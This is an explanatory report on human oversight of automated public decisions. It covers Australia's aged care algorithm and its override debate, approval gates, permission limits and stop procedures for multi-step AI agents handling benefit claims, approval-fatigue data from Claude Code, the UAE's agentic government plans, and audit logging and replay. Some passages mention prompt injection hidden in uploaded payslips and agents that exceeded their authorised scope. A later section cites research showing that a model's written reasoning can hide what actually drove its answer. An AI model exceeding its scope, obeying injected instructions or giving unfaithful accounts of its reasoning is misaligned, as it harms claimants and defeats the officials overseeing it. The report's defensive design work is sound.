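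The ombudsman's findings about the assessors complicate his recommendation to let them replace the algorithm's result. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, summarising a Guardian report, says the department did not enforce its contractors' quality-control duties or verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. Unqualified assessors are already a problem, because the result depends on what they enter, but the department should check their qualifications before it lets them replace the result.

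### Referral instead of override

On 2 July 2026, before the Ombudsman had finished, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn an outcome that understates a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Assessment notices would also have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since November 2025 could seek a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The governing Labor Party opposed the bill, and the law still had no override when Anderson reported in October.

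As the bill went through the Senate, Rae promised a new layer of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government chose a referral procedure, announced in July, that lets assessors send the department any results they consider wrong. Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October, the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee has since asked for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides.

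Referral has some advantages over an override by the assessor. A central team sees cases from every region, so it can apply one standard and notice recurring faults. But Hartley has to wait for the referral, and the team knows her only from her file. The team also needs the legal power to depart from the formula, because otherwise it can only recheck the answers, which the delegate has already done.

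A similar choice arises in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. Parliament has passed the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026. In an announcement with the same title, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes the bill as a reform of who can join the scheme, how it manages plans and how participants can use their funding. Butler, the minister responsible for the scheme, adds in *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* that the bill clarifies how "support determinations" work.

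PWDA, a disability advocacy organisation, objects to the government's plans for automated decisions in the NDIS and wants it to reconsider. It fears a repeat of Robodebt and of the aged care assessments. Aged care suggests that participants need to know more than whether a person takes part in the decision. They need to know whether an official who disagrees with a calculated result is allowed to change it, and whether a reviewer has more power than that official.

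### Overrides with reasons and regional monitoring

A compromise would let delegates override a funding level or priority, require them to record why, and have the department compare override rates between regions. Much of what this requires is in place, since the IAT already asks for a reason and the department monitors use of the override button. At present, these measures discourage overrides of ongoing home support.

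This design would limit the regional differences that worry the government. Suppose the formula puts 22% of applicants in every region at the highest level. If delegates override 4% of results, the share at that level stays between 18% and 26%, even if every override goes in the same direction. To reach the old extreme of 60%, they would have to override at least 38% of results, and the department would almost certainly notice.

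The override rate alone would not show whether the delegates or the formula was right. If delegates override 4% of results in one region and 12% in another, the second region may have more generous delegates, or it may have more people with diseases that the formula handles badly. To find out, the department could have experienced assessors reassess a sample of the cases, as in the housing-benefit example. If the assessors mostly agreed with the delegates, the formula would need correcting, and if they mostly disagreed, the delegates would need better guidance.

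Judging individual delegates by their override rates would be a mistake. If a delegate decides 100 cases a year and the normal override rate is 4%, they have about a one in 20 chance of reaching eight or more overrides by luck alone. If the contract manager called delegates about high rates, many would stop overriding, as advisers did in Poland's employment offices. A high rate should therefore lead to a recheck of the cases before anyone blames the delegate.

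The more serious objection is cost. An assessor who has just spent three hours with Hartley has much more reason to raise her level than to lower it, and the Senate's bill covers only results that are too low. Most overrides would therefore increase spending or lengthen the queue for others. The present division of roles could partly address this. The assessor could propose the override and give the reason, and a delegate who had not met Hartley could decide. Hartley would get the calculated level while she waited, so that disagreeing with the algorithm did not leave her with less help than accepting its result.

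Nobody has shown that this would work in Support at Home. If the department kept records of the overrides in its trials, it could check how often assessors used them, for whom, and whether a second assessor would have agreed. It could then allow overrides in a few regions, by assessors whose qualifications it has verified, and compare the results with regions that keep the ban. On present evidence, that seems a better risk than a general ban, because assessors would have to leave a written reason for each override that someone could check. Under the ban, a bad result from the formula can take effect even when the assessor has signed it off correctly.

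## Approving, limiting and stopping AI agents that act in many steps

Australia's aged care algorithm turns one set of answers into one funding level, so a delegate who disagrees has a single result to dispute. An AI agent may take 20 actions on one case, choosing each one based on the result of the last. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates two properties that determine what an agent can do. Its action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides how to reach a goal. An agent that plans freely but can only read files may be safer than one that follows a strict script but can send money.

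### Brandt's claim, action by action

Suppose Ilse Brandt's city replaces its overnight program with an agent that can read documents, write emails and use the city's case and payment systems. While the agent compares her payslip with the tax record, it is advisory, because nothing happens to Brandt. Once it emails her employer to ask about the €500, it has acted, although the city has decided nothing about her claim. The line between advisory and autonomous now runs through a single task, and the city has to settle for each step whether the agent may take it alone. It might settle them like this:

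| The agent's action | Can the city undo it? | Does a person approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the form and the payslip | Nothing to undo | No |
| Fetch Brandt's tax record | Nothing to undo | No |
| Ask Brandt about the €500 | No, but the question does little harm | No |
| Ask her employer about the €500 | No, the employer now knows about her claim | Yes |
| Compute the award | Yes | No |
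| Save a draft in the case file | Yes, if the system keeps earlier versions | No |
| Record the award as the city's decision | Only through a formal reversal | Yes, if the award is lower than her own figures imply |
| Send the decision letter | No, the city can only send a correction | No, if it matches the recorded decision |
| Schedule the payment | Yes, until the first of the month | No, if it matches the recorded decision |
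| Delete the uploaded payslip | No | The agent has no permission to do this |

The email to the employer is easy to mistake for research. IMDA similarly contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Brandt can answer the question herself, so the agent should ask her before emailing the employer.

One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, a private company that sells an agent platform and uses it for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits some of them. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer to approve the fix. It is not allowed to handle the remaining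 10%, which include security changes.

A benefits office could use the same three tiers. But the case study gives the savings without an error rate, and Dayos has a product to sell. Dayos also seems to overrate reversibility. It puts access requests in the tier it calls fully reversible, but if the agent lets the wrong person into a folder, that person will still know what they read after their access is removed.

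### Twenty steps at 99%

If each step succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability r^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will therefore complete a 20-step task without an error about 82% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

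If an agent processes 500 claims a day and gets 82% of them right, about 90 claims a day will have at least one error. To get 99% right, it could make no more than one error in about 2,000 steps.

The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. An agent may detect a failed database query and retry it, and some errors, such as a typing mistake in an internal note, hurt nobody. Errors also tend to cluster. If the agent misreads Brandt's income, the calculation, the letter and the payment will all be wrong, while a simpler claim has no errors. The same total number of errors would then leave more than 82% of claims error-free, with several errors in each of the rest. This gives the city a reason to check the income figure before the agent uses it.

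### Limits that the agent cannot talk its way around

AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, so a public body shouldn't rely on an agent to obey its instructions. If the city tells an agent "never change bank details", the agent will probably comply, but removing its account's permission to write to that field prevents the change even if it doesn't. IMDA prefers this kind of limit, and advises organisations to add monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

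Restricting permissions also helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as an uploaded payslip. The software developer Simon Willison worries more about this than about accidental damage, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A benefits agent can't work without such access, because it needs personal data and a way to pay people. But the city can limit it to one claimant's file at a time and let it pay only into the account already on record.

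*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data an agent can reach, from action control, which governs what it may do at the moment it acts. For Brandt, action control could mean that before the payment system accepts an order from the agent, it checks that the payee is the claimant, that the amount matches the recorded award, and that an official has approved the award if the rules require it. An ordinary rule-based program can make these checks without any information about the agent's reasoning.

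The agent needs a credential, a digital key that shows other systems what it may do. IMDA recommends credentials that cover a limited task, expire after a set time or session, and cannot be passed to another agent. They should also give the agent no more power than the person who authorised it has. The city could issue a key that works only for Brandt's claim and lasts 15 minutes, so a stolen or forgotten key soon becomes useless. If the claim waits two days for approval, the agent will need a new key. It should also reread the file before continuing, because Brandt may have sent another payslip.

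Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department. If it logs in under a caseworker's name, the city can't shut it out without shutting out the caseworker too. IMDA concedes that current identity systems work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts other agents.

Spending and volume limits restrict the total damage an agent can do. If an agent makes 500 awards a day averaging €400 a month, each day's work normally commits the city to €200,000 a month. A daily limit of €250,000 in new monthly commitments would stop an agent that kept approving the same claim. It would not help Brandt, because an agent that underpays every tenant spends less than usual. The city therefore also needs a limit on the number of awards that are lower than claimants' own figures imply, much like the refusal threshold that suspends an ordinary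 program.

### Where people click "approve"

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps while working alongside the agent, approve only critical steps, or just observe. If an agent took 20 actions on each of 500 claims a day, staff approving every action would have 10,000 requests to review. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 83 hours, or a full working day for 11 people. Reviewing only the 100 claims with conflicting incomes would take 20 hours.

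Most data on such approvals come from programmers. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives the approval rate as 97%. On its own, that figure is as hard to interpret as the 95% agreement rate for VioGén, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

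Anthropic reported a controlled test with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through a session, one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, according to Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company's automatic check, called auto mode, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

The human result is alarming because the command was meant to be obvious. It is even lower than the 18.5% of wrong suggestions that caseworkers in Los Angeles corrected, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Paid testers may also have cared less about the consequences than people working on their own systems.

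The case for auto mode calls for more caution because Anthropic sells the product and published the test to justify making auto mode the default on several plans. The 89% figure is also hard to judge without knowing what share of harmless commands the check blocks. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

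Hyrax, a software blog, reports that developers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop might come from differences in who reached 50 requests, for instance if people who click quickly get there sooner. If fatigue explains most of it, a caseworker who approved 20 actions per claim would be tired by the third claim, when they would pass 50 requests.

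According to Hyrax, users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan gives people more to disagree about, and many rejections may concern taste rather than safety. Brandt's caseworker could still judge a plan such as "ask Brandt about the €500 and leave it out of the calculation if she confirms it was back pay" far better than 20 separate requests. Approving the plan can't replace the gate before the decision, because the agent may depart from the plan if Brandt gives an unexpected reply.

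An approval must also apply to one exact action. If the caseworker approves an award of €400 and the agent then changes it to €300, the case system should void the approval and require a new one. The approval screen should therefore show the exact amount and payee.

### Interrupting an agent at work

Experienced users of Claude Code let it do more without asking and also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

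Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The data fit that reading but don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. If a benefits agent stopped to ask about the €500, this would have the same effect as a referral rule, without anyone having to write the rule in advance. But an agent that has classified the €1,500 as Brandt's regular wage with high confidence has no reason to ask, so the city still needs its fixed rule for conflicting incomes. Anthropic warns that Claude may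 stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The company also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified each action in isolation. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot.

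Nearly half of those actions were in software development, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. But of the nine actions the agent may perform on Brandt's claim, the city could not take back three: the two questions and the decision letter. The 0.8% is therefore a poor guide to benefits work. Programmers also have to live with an agent's mistakes in their own projects, which gives them a reason to watch it that a caseworker with 100 files may not have.

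Watching is also a weak safeguard when the agent works fast. An agent that acts every three seconds takes another 100 actions in the five minutes a duty officer needs to answer an alert. An approval gate avoids this problem because the agent waits for a person's decision before it acts.

### Stopping between two steps

The city needs two ways to stop an agent. A pause is an instruction to finish the current action and wait. Withdrawing the agent's access makes every other system refuse its requests, which works even if the agent fails to respond to a pause. The city can pause an agent when it suspects a calculation error, but should withdraw access at once if the agent has gone outside its task. Neither method cancels a payment order that the agent has already submitted.

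Suppose the duty officer withdraws access at 2:14 a.m., after the agent has recorded €200 as the city's decision and scheduled the payment, but before it has sent the letter. The case file shows a finished claim, and Brandt will receive €200 without an explanation of how the city reached that amount or how she can appeal. If the officer had acted a few seconds earlier, the file might have shown an award with no payment scheduled, and Brandt would have received no money.

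Within one database, software can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The city can't group a database entry, a bank payment and a letter in this way, because they pass through separate systems. It needs compensating actions instead, which are new actions that counteract the effects of earlier ones:

| What the agent has done | Compensating action | What remains |
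|---|---|---|
| Recorded €200 as the decision | An official withdraws the decision and reopens the claim | Both entries, which should stay in the file |
| Scheduled €200 for the first | An official cancels the order or relabels it as a provisional payment | A missed rent payment, if the official cancels and nobody replaces the money |
| Emailed Brandt's employer | The city writes again to withdraw the question | The employer's knowledge of her claim |

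Undoing everything would be wrong for Brandt, because she is entitled to at least the €200. A program that automatically reversed every unfinished claim would leave her with nothing on the first. It is often better to complete a half-finished case by hand, and someone who knows the benefit rules should decide whether to do so.

If the agent was working on 40 claims when it lost access, and each takes 12 minutes to sort out, one caseworker needs a full day. The city can reduce this work by having the agent leave the letter and the payment until last, so that most interrupted claims contain only drafts. It should also give every payment order a unique reference that the payment system accepts only once. Otherwise, an agent that restarts without a record of its last action may pay Brandt twice.

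Officials should write and test the compensating actions before the agent starts work. A stopped agent should not carry out these actions itself, because whatever made it record the wrong award could also make it get the correction wrong.

### Plans and running services in government

Governments are still working out how to use AI agents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a working group of officials from different countries who want to establish what the use of agents should look like in practice. In *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026), the group says that agents could bring real value, but that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe. The group published the paper in September 2026 as a starting point for its work, and the views are its own rather than official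 OECD policy.

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The revised version recommends regular audits of human approvals, including how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. A two-second response would be a warning sign, because that is too little time to read a payslip. In one of the case studies, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann, the government's technology agency, GovTech, introduced AI coding assistants in phases, starting with its own staff and low-risk systems and without external tools.

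The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has much more ambitious plans. In April 2026, its government announced that it would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". It promised a phased rollout based on continuous assessment of performance and impact, and said it would assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In May, the Cabinet approved the first list of services and told each ministry to form a team that sets its own targets and indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

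Most of the first federal agents seem less ambitious than the plan. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes four, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, and presents them largely as help for staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for employees who answer the public. If advisory tools like this count towards the UAE's 50% target, the country could meet it without handing half of its decisions to software.

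WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency, covers services in individual emirates as well. By the end of October, they stood as follows:

| Service | What the system does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TAMM AutoGov, Abu Dhabi | Renews certain licences and medical appointments automatically | Running |
| Trade licence renewal, Ajman | Renews the tenancy contract if necessary, then the licence | First transaction announced in July |
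| Dubai Electricity and Water Authority | Handles tasks such as activating electricity and water | 16 of 21 services converted, by the authority's own count |
| Mahboub, Dubai's transport assistant | Pays fines and then renews the vehicle registration | Developed, public launch unconfirmed |
| Federal 50% target | Covers government sectors, services and operations | Planned, two years from April 2026 |

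The published results mostly measure volume. According to WAM, TAMM, the platform that includes AutoGov, serves 3.8 million users and processes 95% of requests with AI. These figures cover the whole platform, including conversations in which AI only helps with a request. They don't show how many licences AutoGov renewed by itself or how many of those renewals were mistakes.

In a design guide issued in August 2026, the UAE's committee for agentic AI told agencies to get customers' consent before an agent acts and to inform them once it has finished. The customer therefore decides whether the agent acts. This works well for renewals, because a shop owner knows better than any official whether the shop still needs its licence. It can't protect someone whom an AI tax agent selects for an audit, since nobody would ask for that person's consent. Consent can also go out of date if customers agree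 only once to all future renewals, for instance when a customer's shop has closed.

In an opinion piece, Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the UAE plan "reckless". They argue that an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, that a chain of automated steps hides where the mistake began, and that citizens will have to prove the system wrong. Their examples, which include Robodebt, are older systems that cut benefits or accused people of fraud, so they are weak evidence about licence renewals but much more relevant to tax audits. The objection to rewarding speed is stronger, because the government will judge ministers on the rollout, and adding an approval gate slows it down.

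The target was still in place in late November, when WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) reported training agreements with nine technology companies. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries can build and run their agents. The platform could enforce the same permission limits everywhere and let officials withdraw a faulty agent's access in one place. It could also spread a bad update to many ministries at once. The UAE would therefore do well to try each update in a single ministry first and publish how many of the agent's actions staff or customers had to reverse.

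## What a log must record for a decision to be reconstructed

A ministry needs a record of what an agent did and what people changed afterwards if it wants to publish how many of the agent's actions people reversed. An appeals officer needs much the same record for a single case. Reconstructing a decision means showing from records what an authority decided, on what data, with which version of the system, and who took part. Much of this has to go into the audit log when the decision is made, because nobody can recover it later.

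The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs universal credit, a benefit, largely online. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), a study for the Child Poverty Action Group, reports that when the DWP changes an award for a past month, the new payment statement replaces the old one in the claimant's account. One claimant's statement gave £860 for housing, but his adviser had kept the earlier version, which gave £780. Another adviser reported that officials insisted a client had received a carer's payment because the payment screen showed it, although the client's bank statements did not.

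This evidence comes from interviews and advisers' reports, so it doesn't show how often the problem misleads anyone. But the replacement is automatic and affects every backdated change. In September 2022, the DWP said showing claimants both versions would require complex technical work. It is much easier to design a log from the start to add each correction as a new entry and keep the old one.

### Seven questions at an appeal

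Suppose Ilse Brandt appeals against her €200 award after six months. By then the tax office has split her income into €1,000 of wages and €500 of back pay, the city has updated its software, and the officials who ran it have changed jobs. An appeals officer who looks only at the current data and software will find nothing wrong with either. To find out what happened, they have to ask:

| Question | What the log must hold |
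|---|---|
| What did the city decide? | The system's output and the official decision, as separate entries with times |
| On which data? | Each value as it stood at that moment, with its source |
| Under which rule? | The version of the rule and the legal provision behind it |
| Which version of the system produced the output? | The exact program or model version; for a language model, also its settings, the full prompt and any documents it retrieved |
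| Who could have changed the result? | The officials involved, their legal authority, and the referral rules in force |
| What did they see? | The values, warnings and documents on their screens |
| What followed? | The notice as sent, the payment and any corrections; for an AI agent, every tool call and its outcome |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, has a similar checklist, which covers whether the audit trail identifies who created, changed and viewed a document and who made the final decision, with dates and times. A decision letter may leave out a complicated calculation, but the audit trail should contain the full calculation, and the agency should provide it on request.

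Technical proposals use similar fields. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) groups them under six headings, including a separate record of human overrides. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) examined more than 25 existing formats for logging automated decisions and found none that connected all four layers of infrastructure it lists as necessary. That finding helps justify the new format the paper proposes. Still, a city that buys software "with logging" should check which of the seven questions can be answered from the log.

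*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) starts from what a reader must be able to do with the record: explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, derive it again (or learn why this is impossible) and challenge it. The limits are easy to forget. If another office finds only "income: €1,500" in Brandt's file, it may treat this as her regular wage and cut a second benefit. The log should therefore state that the figure is the tax office's total for one month and that nobody checked what it included.

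Software can check only in a narrow sense whether a record is complete. From three invented records, Brandes made 164 variants with one defect each. The basic format check caught every missing mandatory field but none of the other defects. It also accepted a record in which the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank. Brandes then examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model classified the statements, though Brandes checked the results. A benefits office could run a better test by having an official answer the seven questions for ten closed claims they did not work on, using only the log.

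### Two specimen records

In the advisory version of Brandt's claim, the caseworker catches the error, and the log reads:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12 May, 02:10 | Program version 4.2 reads income for April. Form: €1,000. Tax record: €1,500 |
| 02:10 | Rules of 1 January, section 12: 800 − 40% × 1,500 = 200. Suggested award: €200 |
| 10:31 | Caseworker 17 opens the claim. Screen shows €200, both incomes and the warning "Form and tax record differ by €500" |
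| 10:33 | Caseworker 17 opens the payslip |
| 10:38 | Caseworker 17 changes income to €1,000. Reason: "Payslip lists €500 back pay, which section 12(3) excludes" |
| 10:39 | Caseworker 17, who has authority to decide housing-benefit claims, adopts €400 |
| 10:45 | City sends letter (copy attached) with the award, the income used and the appeal deadline |

In the autonomous version, nobody catches it:

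| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12 May, 02:10 | Program version 4.2 reads income for April. Form: €1,000. Tax record: €1,500 |
| 02:10 | Rules of 1 January, section 12: 800 − 40% × 1,500 = 200. Award: €200 |
| 02:10 | Referral rule 3, "refer if incomes differ by more than €600": difference €500, no referral. Benefits manager raised threshold from €100 on 20 April. Reason: "backlog" |
| 02:11 | Program records €200 as the city's decision, under the director's order of 1 February on automatic awards |
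| 02:11 | Program schedules €200 for 1 June |
| 05:00 | City sends letter (copy attached) |
| 1 June, 06:00 | Payment system sends €200. Views of the file by staff since 12 May: 0. Holds: 0 |

An advisory system's log has to record what the person saw and did, as well as what the software did. If the caseworker had accepted €200, the appeals officer would want to know why. If no warning appeared, that would suggest a fault in the screen. If the warning appeared but the caseworker never opened the payslip, the cause might be automation bias or too little time. If they read the payslip and still accepted €200, they may have misunderstood the rule on back pay. A log that holds only "accepted, 10:39" can't show which of these happened. The eight minutes between opening the file and deciding show only that the caseworker had time to read it, since the file may have sat open during a phone call.

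In the autonomous version, the most useful entry is the one for the referral rule, which shows that a caseworker would have received the claim if the manager had not raised the threshold. The program has to log the rule even when it doesn't refer a claim, because otherwise the appeals officer can't tell whether the claim fell below the threshold or somebody had switched the rule off. The city can also search the log for every claim since 20 April in which the incomes differed by €100 to €600, to find other tenants with the same problem before they appeal.

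Logs for AI agents need more entries because agents take more steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. If a duty officer withdraws an agent's access just after it requests a payment, a log without outcomes would not show whether the payment system accepted the order. A busy agent produces thousands of entries a day. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests linking these entries into decision paths, so that an investigator can trace Brandt's award back to the document that supplied the €1,500.

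### Records that Canada deleted every day

Canadian immigration officers have used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that arranges applicants' data in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. The immigration department deleted Chinook's spreadsheets and the officers' working notes every day. When Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian applicant, challenged her study permit refusal, she argued that a court could not review the decision without this material.

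Canada's Federal Court (2024) ruled in Mehrara's favour on the permit but against her on the records. The court could decide the permit question from her detailed study plan and the officer's reasons alone, because the two did not match. The department's main case system also held all the information in the spreadsheets except the working notes. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary from Administrative Law Matters, explains that the judge considered the deleted items irrelevant to the review Mehrara had asked for.

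The judge added that this might not hold in other cases, particularly where Chinook displayed "risk indicators", warnings based on patterns in past applications. He said that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", which seems too mild. An applicant who doesn't know what the officer saw can't tell whether it affected the decision, and by the time a court reviews the case, the record of the display has been deleted. The department could at least keep what Chinook displayed until the deadline for a challenge has passed.

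Officials can't safely rely on explaining a gap in the record later. In another Canadian case, an officer refused a study permit with the note "Integrated search noted, 4x", and nothing in the record explained the note. The government later produced documents about the applicant's earlier applications, but the Federal Court held that the government could not use them to supplement the officer's reasons. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) reports a similar ruling in a case involving a woman from Nepal. Brandes gives a practical reason for this strictness: a reader cannot tell an accurate explanation written afterwards from a rationalisation.

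### Running the decision again

A recording shows what the system did, while a replay runs the same version on the same data to see whether it produces the same result. This usually works with rule-based software. If the city runs version 4.2 on Brandt's April data, it will get €200 again. If it changes only the income to €1,000, it will get €400, which shows that the income figure caused the error. The city must use the stored data, because a replay with the corrected tax record would give €400 and hide the original error.

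The city also has to keep the old program working, along with the rate tables it used. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to design systems that can run earlier versions of their rules, because they may need to make backdated decisions.

Language models are harder to replay. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each candidate for the next token is, and the software normally picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Another setting, the seed, fixes the sequence of random numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that outputs can still differ when both settings are fixed, contrary to a common assumption.

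The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of such sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

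The order of the sums can change because a supplier's computers process many customers' requests together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises September 2025 work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identified the varying size of these batches as the main reason answers differ at temperature zero. Brandt's answer could therefore depend on how many other requests reached the supplier at the same time, a number the city can't record.

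Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to keep the order of the sums the same for every batch size, which slows the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. Fixing the order for all of them cut output by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. LLM-42 instead generates all text in the ordinary way. When a request needs a reproducible answer, it then checks the text and redoes it where necessary. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the calculations and reports 15% to 324% more output than the fixed-order method on three large models. Both papers tested their own systems.

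For a benefits office, even the slow method may be fast enough. If a model writes 5,000 tokens on each of 500 claims, the 2.5 million tokens take about 100 minutes at 415 tokens a second, compared with about 45 minutes at the normal speed in that test. A city that runs its own model overnight could accept that, though times would differ with another model or computer. If the city rents its model, the supplier would have to offer the method.

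Suppliers also withdraw old versions of their models. In the UK, a universal credit claimant with a reason for the delay can usually ask for a decision to be changed up to 13 months later, when the version used may no longer be available. Some suppliers may change a model without telling customers, and *Beyond Reproducibility* cites a method for detecting when a supplier has substituted a cheaper or less precise version. The city should log the exact version number and try to agree by contract how long that version will remain available. It could also run a model whose files it is allowed to copy, and store those files with the surrounding software. If neither is possible, the complete input and output may be the only remaining evidence.

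Getting the same answer every time also doesn't make it correct, because a model that misreads Brandt's payslip will misread it on every run. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether and treats variation as essential to how these models work. That goes too far for benefits, where two tenants with identical files should get identical awards, but variation can be informative in an investigation. If the city runs Brandt's claim 100 times and gets €200 in 70 runs and €400 in 30, her award depended partly on chance. A single rerun would most likely have given €200 and seemed to confirm the decision.

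*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an organisation can control variation in a process without eliminating variation inside the language model it uses. The city could let a language model read the payslip and store one figure, the regular wage. An ordinary program would then calculate the award from that figure. The city could rerun the calculation exactly and check the stored figure against the payslip. This is better than asking the language model for the award, even if the model is usually right.

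### The model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text is itself an output of the model, and it is not a reliable explanation of the decision because it may leave out the cause of the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by putting a hint into the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer, but the written reasoning does not reveal the hint's influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint less than 20% of the time. These are artificial tests, so the figure does not measure how often explanations of benefit decisions are false. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites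 evidence that how closely the written reasoning matches the actual cause of an answer depends on the model and the task.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A model's written reasoning is therefore more likely to reflect what it did when the task is a long calculation than when the task is judging whether a tenant seems credible.

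*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that plausible legal reasoning may mask biases a model learned from its training data. Suppose the model does not count Brandt's €500 as back pay and writes that "the employer's description is unclear". It might have written the same sentence if the real cause were her surname. The city could check this by running the claim many times with only the surname changed and comparing the results. It would need to test many claims to draw conclusions about bias in general.

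The log should still include the model's reasoning, labelled as the model's text and kept separate from the city's reasons. If the reasoning contains "treating €1,500 as the regular wage", the appeals officer knows to check that figure. If an official adopts "the employer's description is unclear" as the city's reason, the appeals officer can hold the city to it and check the payslip, regardless of how the model produced its output.

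### Records beyond the single case

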